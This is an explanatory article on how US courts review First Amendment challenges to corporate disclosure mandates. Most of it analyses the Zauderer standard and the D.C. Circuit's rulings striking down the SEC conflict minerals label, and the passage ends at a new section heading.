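# Compelled Commercial Speech Challenges to Corporate Disclosure Mandates

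## How US courts review laws that make companies disclose information

A compelled commercial speech challenge is a lawsuit in which a company, or a trade association acting for it, argues that a law requiring it to publish or report information violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment protects freedom of speech against federal, state and local government, and courts have long read it to protect the choice to stay silent as well. Compelled speech is anything a law requires a person or company to say. Businesses have raised the argument against product warnings, securities rules, climate reports, drug-price reports and a California law on AI training data. The results have varied widely, largely because judges have applied different tests.

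### Why a duty to disclose is a speech question

In 1894 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down a statute that required employers to give dismissed workers a letter explaining why they had lost their jobs. The case involved a business that did not want to give its reasons. The court held that liberty of speech includes a "correlative liberty of silence". According to *The Law of Compelled Speech*, an article in the Texas Law Review, this was the first state statute struck down on free speech grounds.

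The US Supreme Court's best-known rulings on compelled speech are about belief and opinion. A state may not make schoolchildren salute the flag, make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die", or make newspapers print replies from candidates they have criticised. A line in a financial report seems different, and some judges have treated it differently. In a 2005 case about companies that manage pharmacy benefits, the judges who wrote the controlling opinion rejected the idea that thousands of routine disclosure rules, such as those for product labels, accident reports, securities filings and tax returns, need an extensive First Amendment analysis.

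The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, quoted that passage with approval in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about drug-price reports in Oregon. But it held that every law requiring disclosure must face some form of First Amendment review. The court distinguished direct disclosure requirements, which make a company itself give information to customers, investors or the public, as a warning label does, from government reporting requirements. Under the latter, a company must file information with an agency, which may then publish it.

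The dispute is usually about the level of scrutiny, meaning how much justification a judge demands from the government. The method for choosing that level is fairly settled for direct disclosure requirements. The judge starts with strict scrutiny, the hardest test, and applies an easier one only if the required statement counts as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit found the method less clear for requirements to report to the government.

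The choice of test tends to decide the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, whereas most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that the most lenient test applies. On their account, the test depends on how a judge classifies the disclosure, which is why both sides put so much effort into arguing about classification.

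### Strict scrutiny

The Supreme Court restated the general rule in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), decided 8-1. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors, which it defined to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, challenged the ban as it applied to her speech. The lower courts had treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct and required little more than a rational purpose. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that laws that regulate speech by its subject or message are "presumptively unconstitutional" and that the government has to prove otherwise.

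A judge applying strict scrutiny works through these steps:

1. Does the law regulate speech because of its content? A law that dictates what a speaker must say ordinarily does.
2. Does the government have a compelling interest, meaning a purpose of the highest importance?
3. Has the government proved that the law is narrowly tailored to that purpose? If a measure that interferes less with speech would do the job, the law fails.

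A disclosure law is most vulnerable at the third step, because a government that wants the public to know something can often publish it without the company's help. The Supreme Court used that reasoning in *Riley* (1988), a case about charity fundraisers.

Few corporate disclosure laws silence a speaker or allow one point of view while forbidding the other, as Colorado's law did. But the Supreme Court also described California's requirement that clinics deliver a state message, the subject of an earlier case, as a regulation of content, so compelled statements start under the same presumption. The Court then preserved an exception for laws that require only factual, noncontroversial information in commercial speech, which Colorado's law did not fit. According to CAFE's *Case Brief SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban Chiles v. Salazar*, Justice Elena Kagan went further in a separate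 opinion joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, suggesting that a law regulating content without favouring a viewpoint might escape strict scrutiny. That would help disclosure laws a good deal, but only two justices signed the opinion.

### Intermediate scrutiny

Commercial speech, typically advertising, proposes or informs a commercial transaction. The test for laws that restrict it comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted electricity use. The shortage eased, but the regulator kept the ban to save energy, and a utility sued.

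The Court gave two reasons for protecting such advertising less than other speech. Sellers know their products and markets well, so they can check the accuracy of what they say. They also have money at stake, so an overbroad rule is less likely to frighten them into silence. Lesser protection still leaves the government with something to prove:

1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it and the inquiry stops.
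2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the law directly advance that interest? Remote or speculative support will not do.
4. Does the law burden no more speech than the interest requires?

In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court relaxed the fourth step to require a reasonable fit between the law and its goal, rather than the least restrictive means.

New York passed the second step because nobody doubted the importance of saving energy, and the third because advertising raises demand. Its separate argument about fair electricity rates failed the third step because the link between advertising and rates was too uncertain. The ban failed the fourth step because it covered all promotional advertising, including advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might have cut energy use. In this, the leading case on restricting commercial speech, the Supreme Court suggested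 compelled disclosure as a milder alternative. The regulator could require advertisements to state the relative efficiency and expense of the service on offer.

### Zauderer review

Five years later the Court had to decide how leniently to review such a disclosure requirement. In 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He received more than 200 inquiries and filed suits for 106 of the women. In the advertisement, he promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might still owe litigation costs, which lawyers count separately from fees.

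Ohio required a lawyer who advertised a contingent fee, payable only out of winnings, to disclose that clients might be liable for costs even if they lost. Its disciplinary authorities considered it deceptive to omit this. The Ohio court also implied that the lawyer had to state the percentage charged, but it never defined that duty precisely.

Zauderer argued that Ohio should have to justify this disclosure requirement as strictly as it would a ban on advertising. The Supreme Court (1985) disagreed, reasoning that a ban keeps information from the public, whereas Ohio had only required him to provide somewhat more. Since the Court protects commercial speech chiefly for its value to consumers, it held that an advertiser's constitutional interest in withholding a particular fact is "minimal". Ohio had also disciplined Zauderer for using a drawing of the device and for giving legal advice in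 the advertisement. The Court treated these as restrictions on speech, which required the stricter justification, and ruled against the state on both.

Courts have drawn the following test from the decision:

1. Is the required statement commercial speech?
2. Is it purely factual?
3. Is it uncontroversial?
4. Is the requirement reasonably related to a government interest? In Zauderer's case the interest was preventing the deception of consumers.
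5. Is the requirement justified, and light enough that it does not discourage the company from speaking at all?

This standard is lenient mostly because of what the government does not have to do. Ohio did not have to commission a survey to show that readers misunderstood the advertisement, because the risk was obvious. It also did not have to show that no milder measure would work, and it could address one part of a problem without addressing the rest.

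Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had greatly overstated the difference between compelling speech and suppressing it. He would have required a state to show that a disclosure rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary, a test close to intermediate scrutiny. His view did not prevail in 1985, but companies get much of the protection he wanted whenever they persuade a judge that a disclosure fails the second or third step and so falls outside Zauderer review.

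### One disclosure under all three tests

Suppose a city requires restaurants to print the number of calories in each dish on the menu, and a restaurant association sues.

The city should win under Zauderer review. A menu offers food for sale, so the speech is commercial. A calorie count is a measurement, and few people would call it controversial. Giving diners this information is reasonably related to public health, and the restaurant pays only for testing and printing. The city would need little evidence beyond common sense.

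Intermediate scrutiny would be harder for the city to satisfy. Reducing diet-related disease is a substantial interest, but the city would have to show that printed calorie counts advance it, most likely with studies of what diners order when they see the numbers. If the studies found no change, the city might assert a different interest, such as informing diners who already want to count calories. The association would argue that the rule is too broad because it covers small cafes and dishes that change daily. A carefully drafted ordinance would probably survive, though the outcome would depend on the evidence in the record.

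The city would probably lose under strict scrutiny. Even if a judge accepted public health as a compelling interest, the association would argue that the city could instead post calorie figures on its own website or pay for a health campaign. The city's best reply is that few people check a city website while ordering lunch. This is a fair point about effectiveness but a weak basis for overcoming a presumption that the law is invalid.

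### Telling commercial speech from other speech

Restaurant menus are an easy case, but for harder ones courts turn to *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983). Youngs made contraceptives and wanted to send the public unsolicited mailings about them, which a federal statute prohibited. Most of the mailings offered products for sale, but a few were pamphlets that promoted condoms and also discussed venereal disease and family planning. Youngs argued that these pamphlets deserved full First Amendment protection.

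The Supreme Court looked at three features of the pamphlets, now known as the Bolger factors: Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. None of these would have been enough alone. Together they strongly supported treating the pamphlets as commercial speech, although the Court added that a future case need not have all three. An advertiser could not gain full protection by adding some discussion of a public issue. (Youngs won anyway, because the mailing ban failed intermediate scrutiny.)

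These factors were a way to sort material that a company had chosen to send to potential buyers, and they work poorly for a report that an agency demands. Such a report is not an advertisement, and it proposes no transaction, even when it contains prices. The company files it because the law requires it, not to make a profit. Only the reference to a product is likely to be present, and a report about a whole company may lack even that.

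Applied literally, the factors would take many routine filings out of the commercial category and subject them to strict scrutiny. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit thought this made little sense. If Oregon had ordered drug companies to announce price increases in their television commercials, the announcements would probably have counted as commercial speech and received the easier review. Requiring the same facts in a yearly report burdens a company less, yet could face a stricter test. Judges in that circuit therefore treat the factors as a starting point and also ask whether a statement communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. More disclosures count as commercial speech under this approach, but it is still very much open to dispute whether information about a company's general conduct, rather than what it sells, qualifies.

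### What the Supreme Court did to "uncontroversial" in 2018

For three decades, the word "uncontroversial" had little effect, until a case about abortion. During that time, courts usually treated factual disclosures by businesses as commercial speech and upheld them under Zauderer review, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount.

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as NIFLA, the Supreme Court ruled against two accurate notices required by a California law aimed at centers that offer pregnancy-related services and oppose abortion. According to Justia's summary, licensed clinics had to tell women that the state provided free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give them a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to tell women that California had not licensed them to provide medical services.

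The licensed clinics' notice did not qualify for Zauderer review because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because it concerned abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The other notice was about the centers themselves, but it failed because it burdened their speech. The Daily Signal's *In a Win for Free Speech*, from a conservative outlet that welcomed the ruling, repeats the Court's example of a billboard reading "Choose Life", which would also have had to carry the state's notice. A true statement can therefore fail even the lenient test if it crowds out what the speaker wanted to say.

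In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court tried to limit its ruling's effect on ordinary regulation by saying that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. But it did not define "uncontroversial" or settle how far *Zauderer* review extends.

### Does Zauderer reach beyond deceptive advertising?

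Zauderer's advertisement was misleading without the added words, and the Court's holding refers to preventing deception. Some judges and many business plaintiffs therefore conclude that the lenient test covers only disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech. Under this narrow reading, the test would not cover the calorie rule, since a menu without calorie counts deceives nobody. Supporters can add that the Supreme Court has used the test only for disclosures that correct misleading speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow reading as a minority position.

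Most courts also accept purposes other than preventing deception, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld country-of-origin labels on meat in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014). This broader reading fits the reasoning of the 1985 decision better. If a company has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate facts about what it sells, that interest is no greater when the government's purpose is to protect health rather than prevent deception. *Chiles* gives the broader reading mild support because the Supreme Court described the exception without mentioning deception, but it was summarising the law in passing, in a case that had nothing to do with corporate disclosure.

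A related question is whether Zauderer review applies beyond advertisements and labels to annual reports, websites and agency filings. The difficulty with the Bolger factors matters here too, because a judge who finds that a filing is not commercial speech will not apply Zauderer review. Some courts avoid both questions by first testing the law under intermediate scrutiny. If it passes, they need not decide whether an easier test applies.

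### What makes a fact controversial?

A fact might be controversial because people disagree about whether it is true, or because it is true but relates to a political dispute. NIFLA involved the second kind. Two Ninth Circuit rulings show how differently judges can apply the term "controversial" to science.

The city of Berkeley required mobile phone retailers to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The industry pointed to scientific disagreement over whether such radiation is harmful. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the court upheld the ordinance under Zauderer review despite this disagreement. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the court found the ordinance did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy.

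California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list of carcinogens, and in 2017 it listed the weedkiller glyphosate. Inside Class Actions' *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement* (2023) traces the listing to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had concluded that the chemical was "probably carcinogenic". Farm groups and the manufacturer Monsanto sued. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit treated intermediate scrutiny as the normal test for compelled commercial speech and Zauderer review as an exception, which the warning did not qualify for. WLF, which had filed a brief against the warning, quotes the judges in its *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) as calling it a "controversial, fiercely contested message". According to ELR's *National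 Ass'n of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the state lost under intermediate scrutiny by two votes to one because none of the warnings it proposed was narrowly drawn.

The two rulings are partly compatible because Berkeley's notice referred customers to guidelines that a federal agency had issued, while California's warning implied a disputed cancer risk. But the later ruling lets companies argue that an unresolved scientific dispute can keep a court from applying Zauderer review even without a political controversy, an argument the earlier ruling seemed to prevent.

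A company's dislike of the required message is not enough to defeat a disclosure law. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld federal picture warnings for cigarette packs under Zauderer review, over the manufacturers' objections. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may, without saying so, be more suspicious of disclosures that portray a product as harmful than of those that merely explain how it works. The glyphosate ruling fits that pattern, but the phone and cigarette rulings do not, because courts let both warnings stand even though they told customers about a possible danger.

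## The conflict minerals rule and the label the court struck down

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had helped pay for a war in Central Africa, and to publish a set phrase about any product for which they could not rule this out. The rule concerned danger to other people, unlike warnings on phones and cigarettes, which tell customers about dangers to themselves. Manufacturers challenged the phrase, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for them in 2014 and again in 2015. In the second ruling, *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015), Judge Randolph, who wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Srinivasan, who dissented, disagreed about nearly every step of the First Amendment analysis.

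### How the rule worked

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) raised money from small, primitive mines by extorting the operators or running the mines themselves. The mines produce gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. Tantalum goes into phones and camera lenses, tin into car parts and tungsten into power tools, so many kinds of manufacturers use at least one of the four. Before the metal reaches a factory, it passes through regional trading houses and a smelter, which may be in another country.

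Congress responded with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mainly about financial regulation. It directed the SEC to make companies trace these minerals and publish what they found, on the theory that publicity would steer manufacturers away from suppliers that funded armed groups. The SEC carried out the instruction in Rule 13p-1, which it adopted by three votes to two. A company works through the rule in this order:

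1. It checks whether the rule applies. The rule applies to an issuer, a company whose securities are registered with the SEC, if any of the four minerals is necessary to make one of its products or to make the product work. An issuer that hires another firm to do the manufacturing must comply too, and there is no exception for tiny quantities.
2. It makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", a preliminary investigation of whether the minerals came from the DRC or an adjoining country. If it has no reason to think so, or reasonably believes the metal was scrap or recycled, it files a short document called Form SD that describes the inquiry, links to it from its website, and stops there.
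3. If it knows or has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from those countries, it carries out due diligence. This means investigating where the minerals came from and whose hands they passed through.
4. If the doubt remains, it files a Conflict Minerals Report with Form SD and posts the report on its website. The report describes the due diligence, includes a private audit and gives details of the minerals' origin.
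5. In that report it lists the products that have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

Under the Act, a product is "DRC conflict free" if it contains no conflict minerals that directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the DRC or its neighbors. A product containing tin from the DRC can therefore qualify, provided no armed group profits from the tin. The statute refers to products that are "not DRC conflict free". The SEC changed the wording to "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" to make the statement more accurate, hoping to soften First Amendment objections.

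A power tool maker might buy tungsten from a smelter supplied by mines in Rwanda and Bolivia. Rwanda borders the DRC, so the company investigates, but the smelter mixes its ore and cannot tell which mine supplied which batch. The company would have to list its drills as "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", even though it has no evidence that its money reached an armed group. During a two-year phase-in period, or four years for smaller companies, it could instead write "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit.

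The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first on complying with the rule, and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. The agency said it could not quantify the benefits, and it relied on Congress's judgment that disclosure would help bring peace to the Congo.

### The ruling of April 2014

The National Association of Manufacturers sued the SEC, and Amnesty International joined the case on the SEC's side. In 2013 a federal district court ruled for the SEC on every claim, including the First Amendment claim, which it decided under intermediate scrutiny.

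Most of the appeal did not concern speech. The manufacturers argued that the SEC should have exempted trace amounts, that it had no power to cover companies that outsource their manufacturing, and that it had failed to show that the rule's benefits justified its cost. All three appeal judges rejected these arguments. On costs and benefits, Judge Randolph wrote that the SEC could hardly measure lives saved in a distant, obscure conflict, and that Congress had ordered it to issue a rule regardless. The same lack of evidence counted heavily against the government in 2015, when the First Amendment claim depended partly on whether the rule worked.

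The manufacturers' First Amendment claim challenged only the requirement to describe the listed products, in the filing and on their websites, as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". They did not object to investigating their supply chains, reporting the results or listing the products.

The manufacturers won on that claim by two votes to one. Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had limited Zauderer review, the lenient test for factual disclosures, to rules that prevent consumer deception, and the SEC had admitted that this rule did not. Randolph therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether strict scrutiny was the proper test, and held that the label burdened more speech than necessary. The manufacturers had suggested letting companies describe their products in their own words, or having the SEC use the filings to compile its own list of products linked to the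 war. The government replied that both alternatives would be less effective, but it offered no evidence.

Amnesty argued that courts should review all securities regulation more leniently. Randolph answered that Congress could then make companies report their board members' political ideologies just by putting the requirement in a securities law.

Judge Srinivasan joined the court's rulings on the other claims but thought the panel should postpone the speech question. The full D.C. Circuit was about to decide, in another case, whether Zauderer review applied only to disclosures meant to prevent deception.

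### How a case about meat labels undercut that ruling

The other case was *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014). The Department of Agriculture required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Nobody claimed that meat without such a label deceived shoppers. The full court still upheld the requirement, holding that Zauderer review also covers disclosures that serve government interests other than preventing deception. In doing so, it overruled the part of the April decision that had kept the conflict minerals label out of Zauderer review.

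The meat decision also helped the SEC. The full court held that the government must prove its rule advances its goal under intermediate scrutiny but not under Zauderer review, because a requirement to state a fact about a product obviously serves the goal of telling consumers that fact.

The decision confirmed that a disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" to qualify for Zauderer review, but it did not explain what "uncontroversial" means. The meat companies had barely contested the point. Randolph found the result puzzling because Canada and Mexico were then disputing the labels at the World Trade Organization, in a case the United States lost. He reasoned that if a public quarrel makes a disclosure controversial, country-of-origin labels should have failed.

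The SEC and Amnesty asked the original three judges to reconsider, and the judges agreed in November 2014. In August 2015 the same two-judge majority struck down the label again. Randolph now held that Zauderer review did not apply to statements outside advertising and product labels. He added that even if it did apply, the label would fail because the government had not shown that the rule would reduce violence and because the label was controversial.

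### Whether the place of a statement matters

Randolph read the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* opinion as applying only to advertising. By his count, its short passage on compelled disclosure refers to advertising thirteen times, and the only interest it calls "minimal" is an advertiser's interest in leaving facts out of an advertisement. He also relied on the Court's later decisions in *Hurley* (1995), which concerned the organisers of a Boston parade, and *United Foods* (2001), in which a mushroom company objected to paying for generic mushroom advertising. In his reading, the Court declined to apply *Zauderer* in both cases because neither involved voluntary commercial advertising.

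Meat labels were close enough to advertising for Zauderer review because shoppers see them at the point of sale. The conflict minerals statement would appear in a yearly filing and on a corporate website, under a rule that the SEC described as serving humanitarian ends rather than protecting investors. In 2013 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, had publicly questioned whether securities law was the right tool for such ends. Without Zauderer review, the label faced intermediate scrutiny, as it had in 2014, and failed for the same reasons.

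Srinivasan replied that the 1985 opinion mentions advertising so often because Philip Zauderer had placed an advertisement. He argued that the Court was lenient because information is valuable to consumers, which is equally true of a fact on a website. *Hurley* was not about commercial speech, and *United Foods* merely summarised the 1985 case. No other court had drawn the majority's distinction, and the D.C. Circuit itself had treated corrective statements on a tobacco company's website as commercial speech in 2009.

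Srinivasan then pointed out that the majority would have applied the lenient test if the SEC had ordered companies to print the phrase on every package. A company that had to publish the same words once a year on its website would get more protection, although any company would prefer that arrangement. Randolph blamed this oddity on the meat decision, which had extended Zauderer review beyond deception. That does not answer the objection because, as Srinivasan observed, the mismatch would remain even if the phrase were meant to prevent deception. The packaging requirement would still get the lenient test and the website requirement the harder one.

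Srinivasan's argument is much stronger than the majority's. The majority's rule closely follows the facts of the 1985 case, but the majority doesn't explain why the strength of a company's interest in staying silent should depend on where the disclosure is published. The Ninth Circuit later drew on his dissent when it reviewed Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement.

Srinivasan's opinion is weaker on whether the report was commercial speech at all, a question the majority left undecided. He said it was, because it tells people where the materials in a product come from and because investors might use it in deciding whether to buy the company's shares. The first reason is convincing, because buyers of jewelry or phones may well care where the metal came from. But the second would cover nearly anything a public company might have to report, since almost any fact about a business can affect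 someone's decision to buy its stock.

### Whether the government had to prove that disclosure reduces violence

For his next ground, Randolph assumed for the sake of argument that the lenient test applied and that relieving the humanitarian crisis in the DRC was a good enough reason to compel speech. The government still had to show that the rule would help. As he reconstructed its theory, compliance costs would lead companies to avoid minerals from the region, the armed groups would lose income, and the violence would subside. He called this "entirely unproven".

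The record gave him plenty to work with:

- Congress had held no hearings on the likely effects of section 1502 before passing it.
- The SEC supported its case with little more than statements by two senators and some executive branch officials, and a United Nations resolution.
- One SEC commissioner, Troy Paredes, had voted against the rule because nobody had analysed whether it might make conditions in the DRC worse.
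- By 2015 there were reports that this had happened. Some US companies had stopped buying from the region altogether, miners had lost their jobs, and some had joined armed groups as a last resort.

Randolph acknowledged that other observers expected the rule to help. But the government had the burden of proof, and he thought it had not come close to meeting that burden.

Srinivasan defined the goal more narrowly, as reducing the money that armed groups make from minerals. By that measure the boycotts were evidence of success, since companies that avoid the DRC send less money there. He regarded the unemployed miners as an unintended side effect for Congress to deal with. He also thought a court should ask whether a law was reasonably designed when Congress passed it. Otherwise a law's constitutionality could change from year to year with the news from the region. He added that the Supreme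 Court has told judges to respect the government's predictions in foreign affairs even when it cannot back them with hard evidence.

Later research has mostly supported Randolph's doubts about the policy. In a letter to President Trump in June, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quoted a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO found that the rule had not reduced violence in the DRC and probably had no effect in neighboring countries. The committee leaders also cited the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, who found in 2017 that the legislation had increased the looting of civilians and shifted fighting toward unregulated gold mining areas. This shift is also a problem for Srinivasan's position, because an armed group that moves to an unregulated gold field may not lose much income.

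But a policy can fall short of its goals without violating the First Amendment, and the legal reasoning in this part of the majority opinion has two weaknesses. Randolph claimed to be applying the meat decision, yet he acknowledged in a footnote that it does not require the government to prove that a disclosure will achieve its objective. The two positions can be reconciled. The meat decision excused the government from proof because its goal was to inform shoppers, which a label does automatically, whereas a label does not automatically bring peace to the DRC. Randolph never made this argument, however, and it would put many familiar disclosures at risk, including calorie counts, which cities require partly in the hope that people will eat better.

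The other weakness is that the evidence concerned the whole program rather than the phrase alone. The expense of tracing minerals drove companies out of the region, but the manufacturers had not challenged the tracing. Neither side had evidence of what the phrase added to a report that already described the investigation and listed the products, which a court needed to know to decide the manufacturers' claim. Srinivasan said only that a standard phrase makes reports easier for investors and consumers to use. The court's 2014 reasoning suited the claim better, because the court compared the phrase with other ways of conveying the same information and asked the SEC why those would not be enough.

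### Whether Congress can make a label factual by defining it

In the best-known passage in the case, Randolph wrote in 2014 that products and minerals do not fight wars, so "conflict free" is a metaphor that conveys moral responsibility for the war in the DRC. A company might condemn the atrocities there and sincerely deny any part in them, he reasoned, but the label would still force it to "confess blood on its hands". He repeated the passage in 2015 and held that the phrase was not uncontroversial. Two SEC commissioners had similarly objected that the rule presumed companies guilty by association unless they could prove otherwise.

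The SEC responded that "DRC conflict free" is a technical term defined by statute. It argued that a company using the term in its report is stating whether its investigation showed that a product meets that definition, whatever the words suggest in ordinary conversation.

Randolph rejected this, adopting an argument from the manufacturers' brief that if a definition were enough, the government could make companies repeat any slogan it liked. It could define "environmentally sustainable" or "fair trade" by some measurable standard, then require businesses to say that their products are neither, even if they strongly disagreed.

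Srinivasan, dissenting, agreed that the government could not redefine "peace" to mean war and then make companies use the word. He also agreed that "environmentally unsustainable" would remain an opinion even if a statute tied it to a set quantity of emissions, because readers would take it as one. So both judges thought that a definition cannot by itself turn an opinion into a fact, but they disagreed about how a reader would understand the phrase in the conflict minerals rule.

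Srinivasan thought nobody would mistake the label for a confession, because the term appears in quotation marks in a report about efforts to trace minerals. A company could add any explanation it wished. Using the SEC's model, it could write that it was unable to determine where its minerals came from and that federal securities law therefore required it to describe the products in these words. It could also condemn the war in the same document. He gave little weight to the company's discomfort, since restaurants presumably dislike publishing high calorie counts too.

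He also noted that the two sides disagreed about little. The manufacturers accepted the duty to list the products and presumably would have accepted a duty to quote the statutory definition beside them. Some companies, including Canon, did roughly that while the case was pending. He argued that if requiring the definition would not violate the Constitution, it was hard to see why requiring a shorthand for it would.

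One reply is that a shorthand can lose the qualifications that make the full version fair. GAO (2016) examined a sample of the filings made in 2015 and estimated that 79 percent of the companies had carried out due diligence. About 97 percent of those could not tell whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, so roughly three quarters of all the companies that filed had investigated and still did not know. Without the phase-in option, the label would have fallen mostly on companies like the power tool maker. Their statements would have been accurate, but a reader who saw the phrase in a news story or a campaign leaflet could easily have taken it as a finding that the company was funding a war. Randolph pointed out that strictly true statements can mislead, as Philip Zauderer's promise about legal fees had.

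The two judges also disagreed about what "uncontroversial" means. Srinivasan thought it excludes only statements whose accuracy is open to dispute. Randolph thought it must mean more than that, or it would add nothing to "purely factual". He admitted that he could not say exactly what more it means, or as of what date a court should decide whether a fact has become controversial. The Supreme Court's NIFLA ruling three years later favors Randolph, since the Court found an accurate notice controversial because of its subject. But that notice was about the state's services, while the conflict minerals phrase described a company's own products.

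The majority's case against this phrase is reasonable, and stronger than its other two grounds. The majority did not need the image of blood on a company's hands, which overstates what "not been found to be" would convey. The phrase invited readers to infer blame that most companies' investigations had not established, when a plain sentence about what the company had and had not learned was available. Srinivasan's best answer is that companies were free to write that sentence themselves, right next to the label. Whether that is enough depends on how far a court trusts readers to look past the label, and judges have no settled way of measuring that.

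### What survived

The court's order was much narrower than its reasoning. The court held that section 1502 and Rule 13p-1 violate the First Amendment "to the extent" that they require a company to tell the SEC, and state on its website, that any of its products have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The requirements for the origin inquiry, Form SD, due diligence, the audit, the Conflict Minerals Report and the list of products concerned all remained law.

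The ruling may have left the statute intact. Srinivasan had argued in 2014 that Congress required companies to list certain products but did not prescribe the words to describe them, and that the set phrase came from the SEC. The majority did not resolve whether the statute required the phrase, but said that if the phrase was purely the SEC's choice, only the rule was invalid. In 2015 it noted that the SEC had still not clarified the matter.

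No company ever had to use the label. On May 2, 2014, the SEC suspended the part of the rule that the court had just struck down, and the first company reports were not due until the end of that month. The reported harms in the DRC that Randolph cited in 2015 therefore cannot have resulted from companies using the label. They came from the rest of the program or from companies preparing for it.

A later decision by SEC staff removed far more disclosure than the court had. *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a client notice from the law firm Skadden, describes an April 2017 statement by the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which oversees company filings. The division said it would not recommend enforcement against companies that ignore Item 1.01(c) of Form SD, which contains the due diligence and reporting duties that the First Amendment ruling had left in place.

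| Duty | After the 2015 ruling | SEC staff position since April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquire into country of origin, file Form SD and post it online | Valid | Companies must still comply |
| Carry out due diligence on source and chain of custody | Valid | Staff will not recommend enforcement |
| File a Conflict Minerals Report listing the products concerned | Valid | Staff will not recommend enforcement |
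| Describe products as "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | Unconstitutional | No duty to enforce |

Skadden reported in May 2026 that there had been no notable regulatory change since then. Companies had until June 1 to file Form SD for 2025. Some still do more than the SEC staff will enforce. Sight Sciences, a medical device company, attached a full Conflict Minerals Report to its filing for 2025 and posted it online.

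### What companies have reported since

The number of companies filing under the rule fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, a drop of nearly a quarter, according to GAO figures that Kavanagh reports in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. In 2023 the number rose for the first time since 2014. The court's ruling excused no company from filing, so it does not explain the decline. Kavanagh also notes that the law requires a company to report purchases that supported armed groups but does not punish it for them.

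Many of those that investigate still cannot say where their minerals came from:

| Year of filing | Companies that carried out due diligence and could not determine origin | What they could not determine |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67 percent | The source of the minerals |
| 2022 | 53 percent | Whether the minerals came from the DRC or an adjoining country |
| 2023 | 62 percent | The source of the minerals |

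These figures are estimates from samples. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings gives a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, and GAO described the unanswered question slightly differently from year to year. The figures show no clear trend, but they do show that after a decade of surveys, smelter audits and tracing schemes, more than half of the companies that investigated could not answer the basic question.

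According to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report of October 2024, smuggling is one obstacle to tracing minerals, especially gold. The government has also had trouble tracing them. Dodd-Frank told the Commerce Department to list the world's conflict mineral processing facilities. In 2014 the department listed facilities that handle the four metals but said it could not tell which of them processed minerals that financed armed groups. The difficulty of tracing minerals also weakens one of the alternatives that the D.C. Circuit favored in 2014. Randolph had assumed that the SEC could compile its own list of tainted products from company filings, but if most filings say that the company does not know, such a list would contain little.

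GAO did find some benefits. According to its summary, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, experts and industry representatives say the rule improved the tracking of minerals from mine to factory and made people more aware that buying minerals can support violence.

The main threat to the rule is now political. In their June 2026 letter, which does not mention the First Amendment, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee asked President Trump to consider ending the disclosure requirements, or at least revising or waiving them, as the statute allows on national security grounds. They argued that the rule drives American companies out of Central Africa and leaves its minerals to China, and they quoted a Rwandan mining minister's complaint that it had created an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one. They also repeated an estimate, which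 Randolph had used in 2015, that companies spent about $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance in a year.

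## Two SEC rules on reporting payments that were struck down on other grounds

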